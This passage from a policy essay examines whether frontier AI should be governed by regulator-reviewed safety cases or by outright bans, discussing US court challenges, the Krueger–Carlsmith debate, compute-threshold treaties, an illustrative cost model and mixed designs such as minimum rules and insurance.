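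The effect depends heavily on the drafting, though. The Supreme Court also said that Congress can give an agency discretion, and that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" may do this. A law that required a safety case to be adequate "in the judgement of the regulator" would make the delegation much clearer. A court would then check that the regulator had stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. Judges have traditionally deferred most to an agency's scientific predictions in its own field, and *Loper Bright* did not change how they review findings of fact.

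The developer could next challenge the regulator's reasons. American courts can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored important evidence. The regulator would probably lose if it had written only "the safety case is inadequate", but it would have a good answer if it had given a specific reason, such as "one attempt per task does not show what the model can do". If the regulator had approved a rival's model on the same kind of tests in March, it would also have to explain why it treated this model differently.

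The developer might also argue that it lacked fair notice, meaning that nobody could have known what the law required. This argument is strongest against a penalty. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out sanctions against television broadcasters because the regulator had changed its policy on indecency after the broadcasts. A developer fined for releasing a model with an "unreasonable" risk could make a similar complaint. A vague standard is easier to defend if the law requires approval before release, because a refusal doesn't punish past conduct and the developer can fix the tests and apply again.

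The word "adequate" does not by itself make a law invalid. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Industry groups argued that this gave the agency the power to make law, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in 2001.

Free speech could be a more serious problem. When officials license speech, the Supreme Court requires "narrow, objective, and definite standards" to stop them from silencing people they dislike. Lawyers disagree about whether publishing a model's weights counts as speech. If it does, a test that depends on whether the regulator is satisfied would be very vulnerable to challenge, at least for models that a developer wants to publish openly. So the wording that best survives *Loper Bright*, because it clearly gives the regulator discretion, might be the most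 likely to fail under the First Amendment.

A developer that wins in court usually gets a new decision from the regulator rather than an approval. That could take a year, and the model may be obsolete by then. Most developers would probably rather negotiate, which gives the regulator a lot of power that courts don't review.

### How an outsider would challenge an approval

Suppose the regulator approves Case B and a campaign group wants to stop the release. American courts will hear the group only if it can show a concrete injury to itself or its members that has happened or is imminent. The group would find it hard to meet this requirement by pointing to a small chance of a disaster that could strike anyone.

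In 2006 a federal appeals court did accept a statistical injury. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group with nearly 500,000 members, was challenging a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The court accepted an estimate that two to four of its members would get skin cancer as a result. An AI model with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 Americans would look very different. Spread evenly over 330 million people, the expected number of deaths in a group of 500,000 is tiny:

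1/10,000 × 1,000 × 500,000/330,000,000 ≈ 0.00015 deaths per year

The group would probably fail to get a hearing, even if the risk of a disaster were far above the legal limit. A state government or a company whose systems the model could attack might have a better chance. English courts are more generous about who can sue, requiring a "sufficient interest", but they are also reluctant to second-guess an expert regulator on technical questions.

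A group that did get a hearing would need to know what was wrong with Case B, but the detail about one attempt per task might be in a confidential appendix, and the regulator might have published no reasons. The developer knows everything in its own safety case and can afford excellent lawyers. A regulator worried about being sued therefore has more to fear from refusing a model than from approving one.

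Outsiders would have even fewer grounds to challenge the regulator in court under a law without an approval step. American courts generally will not review an agency's decision to take no action against a company, so a group that thought the government should have suspended a model would usually have no case.

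## Simple prohibitions and mixed designs as alternatives

A legislature that doubts any regulator could judge safety cases well could take the simpler option of forbidding the dangerous development altogether. David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues for an international prohibition in his 2026 essay *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it*. He means that once governments have decided to act, a halt is the easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He sets aside how hard it would be to get them to decide.

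### Krueger's argument and the replies

Krueger imagines a treaty between the United States and China that lets some AI development continue. Each country would have to be sure the other was not secretly using a significant share of its computer chips for something forbidden. They could permit existing models and ban the training of new ones, but people can make an old model more powerful by giving it better tools, or split a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless. To approve new systems as well, the two countries would need standards, and each would prefer tests that favour its own AI. Krueger concludes that an agreement can fail wherever the parties have to negotiate over a subjective judgement.

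He would therefore dismantle the industry that makes advanced chips. A country that broke such a treaty would probably need years to rebuild the factories, which would leave time to negotiate, whereas a country that already had powerful models and data centres could misuse them within days.

One commenter on *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* agreed with the title's claim, arguing that bans on nuclear and chemical weapons have been far easier to enforce than limits on how many or which kinds a country may have. But the chemical weapons ban also requires judgment, because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries keep toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes only if the types and quantities fit those purposes.

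Another commenter objected that Krueger ignores the political difficulty of agreeing to a halt but counts the risk that countries would break a more permissive treaty, which is also a political choice. Krueger replied that he imagines a magic wand that can get a policy adopted but can't control how people behave afterwards. That is a reasonable way to compare how enforceable two policies are. But the commenter pointed out that someone could accept all of this and still prefer regulation for its other advantages, and Krueger's list of coherent positions leaves this one out. Legislators also have to consider the chance of getting a law passed.

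David Manheim, who largely agrees with Krueger, replied in *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements* that the argument needlessly sets treaties against regulation. He argues that countries can deal with fraud, discrimination and liability through their own laws, while a race between great powers needs a treaty, and that research can supply the measurements and definitions both depend on. Krueger answered that he had not meant to oppose the two. He thinks a halt probably has to come before any regulation strong enough to slow AI down much, because countries racing each other won't adopt it.

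Ron Bodkin, commenting on Manheim's post, would instead start with safety cases that get stricter as models get more dangerous. He would require them first from the largest developers in a place like California and later in other countries. He also asked how a ban on research would separate AI from better hardware, general improvements in algorithms, and computational neuroscience.

A reader of Krueger's essay similarly argued for independently reviewed safety cases, and noted that Krueger had co-written an influential paper on them. The reader saw the lack of good tests as a reason to demand more of developers, and asked what would happen if developers spent half their resources on building strong safety cases.

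If no developer could meet a strict standard, requiring a safety case would have the same effect as a ban for a while. But a refused developer can submit a new safety case every few months, and the regulator has to say no each time, whereas to end a ban the developer has to persuade a legislature to change the law. Krueger's worry about points of judgement therefore applies to safety cases even within one country, since every application requires another judgement.

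### Carlsmith's case for keeping a way to approve

Carlsmith calls stopping development "red-lighting" and approving the next step "green-lighting", and thinks a good system should usually be able to do both. One reason to allow green-lighting is that delay leaves people exposed to other risks. He puts the average person's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would easily achieve that, but later decades might not. He therefore warns against waiting for a formal proof of safety.

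A long ban may also stop working. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If a law-abiding developer stood still at that rate, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years:

log₂(10) × 8 months ≈ 27 months

A real ban would probably slow algorithmic progress too, so the secret project might take longer. But if developers tend to evade bans, someone will eventually have to decide whether to let the careful developers continue, and it would help to have worked out beforehand how to decide. Carlsmith concedes that a pure ban could still be right if the danger is extreme and anything more complicated is unworkable.

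Carlsmith thinks green-lighting is hardest between rival countries. An American safety case might contain secrets about how a company built its model. If Chinese officials helped review it, the American government would assume those secrets would immediately reach Chinese projects. There is no neutral third party that both governments would trust.

Most of the difficulties Krueger raises are also international. A domestic regulator does not have to negotiate its standards with a rival power, can inspect a data centre without risking a war, and can punish reviewers who leak secrets. Krueger's essay is therefore a much stronger objection to a treaty requiring safety cases than to a national law requiring them. But his point that nobody has a set of tests that would show a model to be safe applies equally to a national law. And, as Carlsmith says, a national law does little about developers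 in other countries.

### What a ban still has to define

The most detailed plan for a halt shows how much judgement a ban would still require. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to be catastrophic. It sorts new AI training by the number of computing operations:

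| Operations used in training | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The treaty would ban training any new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. It would also ban keeping more than 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors can count chips and operations without deciding whether a safety case is sound.

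These numbers would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10^22 operations could produce a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 today. They therefore also want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Counting chips can't show which research the ban covers, so someone who understands the research has to decide, much as a reviewer of safety cases would.

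Proposed national bans have similar gaps. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as matching or exceeding human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", without saying how broad the range must be. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also bans any system that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the speed-up METR found at Anthropic meets the "greatly accelerate" standard. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), other advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment after a temporary pause, so the bill also contains an approval regime.

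ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. One of its proposed bans covers AI systems "for which there are no safety cases". Taken literally, this wording would let a developer escape the ban by writing an inadequate safety case. If the ban instead requires an adequate safety case, a regulator has to judge whether the developer's case is adequate.

Lifting a ban also takes judgement. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, an established consensus that its methods work, and a monitored project that proceeds with "due caution". In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement asking for "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in". The Office of Sen. Sanders (2026) quotes that statement in a draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres. Although it would be easy to see whether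 somebody is building a data centre, it would be hard to tell when scientists have reached a broad consensus.

A ban reduces the number of judgements and postpones the largest, which is whether to end the ban. This is an advantage because the experts making that decision could take years over it and would probably have better evidence than a reviewer has today, with no particular company waiting for an answer. But a mistake in that decision would affect every developer at once.

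### When review is better than a ban

Whether to accept a fallible reviewer depends on how often the reviewer is wrong and how bad the mistakes are. The following invented figures illustrate this trade-off.

Suppose developers propose 100 systems and 20 of them are unsafe. Each safe system that goes ahead brings a benefit *B*, and each unsafe one does harm *H*. Good reviewers refuse 30% of the safe systems and accept 10% of the unsafe ones. Weak reviewers also refuse 30% of the safe systems but accept 40% of the unsafe ones.

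| Policy | Safe systems that go ahead | Unsafe systems that go ahead | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 80 | 20 | 80*B* − 20*H* |
| Good reviewers | 56 | 2 | 56*B* − 2*H* |
| Weak reviewers | 56 | 8 | 56*B* − 8*H* |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Good reviewers do better than a ban if 56*B* is more than 2*H*, which means that *H* is below 28*B*. They do better than no review if the harm they prevent is worth more than the benefits they block:

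18*H* > 24*B*, so *H* > 1.3*B* (approximately)

Review is therefore the best of the three policies when the harm is anywhere from slightly larger than the benefit to 28 times as large. With weak reviewers, the range shrinks to between 2*B* and 7*B*. If reviewers accepted 70% of unsafe systems, the same share as of safe ones, the range would disappear, because their decisions would be no better than random.

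A legislature could use this reasoning without knowing the exact numbers. If it thinks an unsafe system would do about five times as much harm as a safe one does good, even weak reviewers are worth having. If it thinks the ratio is 20, it should choose a ban unless it can hire good reviewers. The share of unsafe systems matters too. If half of the proposals were unsafe, even good reviewers would beat a ban only when *H* was below 7*B*. This is a reason to become stricter as models become more dangerous, unless reviewers also improve.

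The model's most serious omission is irreversible harm. It adds up gains and losses as though 28 good systems could make up for one bad one, but nothing makes up for human extinction, which would also end the benefits of every earlier system and prevent those of every later one. With good reviewers, each proposal has a 2% chance of being unsafe and still being approved, so the chance that no unsafe system is approved in 50 proposals is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If *H* were 1,000 times *B*, reviewers would have to accept fewer than three in every 1,000 unsafe systems to do better than a ban. Nobody has measured the error rate of people who review safety cases for frontier AI.

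The model also omits other considerations that favour review. It treats a refused system as lost, but the developer can fix the system and apply again. Developers who expect a review may also propose safer systems. Finally, the model assumes that everyone obeys the ban. If a ban drove development into secret projects, it could remove most of the benefit and leave some of the harm.

### Mixing fixed rules with judgement

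Legislators can choose from several designs between a pure ban and a regulator with unlimited discretion. Each would ease part of the problem by addressing a different step of the argument that assessing adequacy requires continuing expert judgement.

Fixed minimum rules can screen out some bad safety cases before an expert reads them, even though no list of rules can identify the good ones. For example, a rule that testers must give the model tools and repeated attempts would exclude Case B, whose testers gave a dangerous model one attempt at each task. In the invented example, suppose such rules caught half of the unsafe systems that weak reviewers would otherwise accept, without blocking any more safe ones. Weak review would then do better than a ban for harms up to 14*B*, compared with 7*B* without the rules.

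Schuett and colleagues suggest a sensible way to decide where such rules belong. They consider nine safety practices separately, including testing models and protecting model weights, and ask how specific each requirement could be and who should write it.

Fixed rules can also decide which models get an expert review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that any model trained with more than a set amount of computation should automatically face an independent investigation before release, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. Under his proposal, governments could block a model that did not meet "high standards of safety", but someone would still have to judge whether a model met those standards.

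American legislators have tried a similar division. A discussion draft described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* would define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and the private organisations that verify developers' work. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of such verifiers, admits that nobody can yet say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. A minimum rule can require more testing but can't determine how much is enough.

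A well-known danger of minimum rules is that companies treat them as all they need to do. BP defended its pressure-relief valves in Texas City by pointing to what other refineries did. A law with minimum rules should therefore state plainly that meeting them does not entitle a developer to approval.

Refusal by default helps when the reviewer lacks information, because the reviewer can then refuse on doubt alone. This makes false acceptance rarer but false refusal more common. Suppose it led weak reviewers to accept only 10% of the unsafe systems but refuse 60% of the safe ones. The net value would be 32*B* − 2*H*, which is better than before whenever *H* is above 4*B*. When the risks are catastrophic, it seems worth refusing more safe systems in order to accept fewer unsafe ones.

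But adopting refusal by default before the regulator is ready would be a mistake. A regulator that refused every application because it had no staff would soon face pressure to approve them all. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval regulation of frontier AI but says that governments should seriously pursue several preparatory steps first.

A safe harbour is a promise that a developer who uses a listed method has met one part of the law. It saves experts from judging the same question repeatedly and gives small developers some certainty. It works best for narrow questions that stay settled, such as how to store a cryptographic key. A safe harbour for the whole safety case would recreate the problem of the required list. Even narrow safe harbours should expire unless the regulator renews them.

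Published decisions help outsiders check the regulator's skill and independence. Other experts can notice, for example, that it accepted an argument in June that it had rejected in March. The regulator could publish its reasoning without the secret evidence, though METR's redacted review shows how much readers may then have to take on trust. Precedents can also shift the standard, as they did in British nuclear power, where unusually cautious plants raised it for later ones. AI developers would have a strong incentive to cite the weakest safety case that had passed, and a regulator that treated that case as binding would lower its standards each time it wrongly accepted a weaker one.

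LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers who choose their own safety auditors have a conflict of interest, and proposes requiring them to buy liability insurance instead. This would give insurers a financial reason to judge the risk well, because they have to pay if they underestimate it, whereas an auditor that makes the same mistake may simply keep its customer. The proposal is an attractive way to improve independence, and it doesn't require the legislature to define adequacy.

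But insurers, like developers, can pay only so much. If the law required $100 billion of cover for a model that could cause $10 trillion of harm, a fair premium would reflect only 1% of the possible harm. Insurers also usually set prices from records of past losses, and frontier AI has few, so they would have to hire people to read safety cases, perhaps the same people a regulator wanted to hire. Insurance therefore suits expensive but survivable incidents, such as a cyberattack on a company, much better than the disasters that safety-case laws mainly address.

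These designs would work better together than separately, but all of them still require somebody to decide whether the safeguards on the newest and most capable model are good enough.

### Assessing risk when nobody is going to stop

All of this assumes that a refusal would stop the developer. Greenblatt expected companies to continue without strong safety cases, and thinks that when development will go ahead anyway, people should usually analyse the risk openly instead of trying to argue that it is acceptably low.

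Suppose an honest analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%. It fails as a safety case for a limit of 0.25%, but the failure changes nothing if nobody can enforce the limit. The analysis may still be useful as a risk assessment. It could show which of two safeguards would reduce the risk more, or produce evidence of danger clear enough to persuade a government to act. Greenblatt is less enthusiastic about tests that could support a safety case if they went well but would not change anyone's behaviour if they went badly.

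This approach avoids the need to separate adequate safety cases from inadequate ones, because no company has to pass an assessment. It also removes one reason to exaggerate safety, since a company doesn't lose its licence by admitting to a 5% risk. Lawsuits, customers and share prices still give companies reasons to exaggerate, so assessments still need outside reviewers. For example, METR could correct Anthropic's account of how fast its research was accelerating even though Anthropic was not seeking approval.

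Greenblatt's preference depends on his pessimism about governments, and he says that someone much more optimistic about regulation might disagree. A legislature can change whether companies have to stop. If it has the votes to make refusals binding, it would give up its main power over developers by replacing safety cases with risk assessments. If it doesn't, it could still require developers to publish their risk estimates and let outsiders review the evidence. Those outsiders would gain experience with real systems, and a later legislature that wanted to make their decisions binding would have some record of how good their judgement was.
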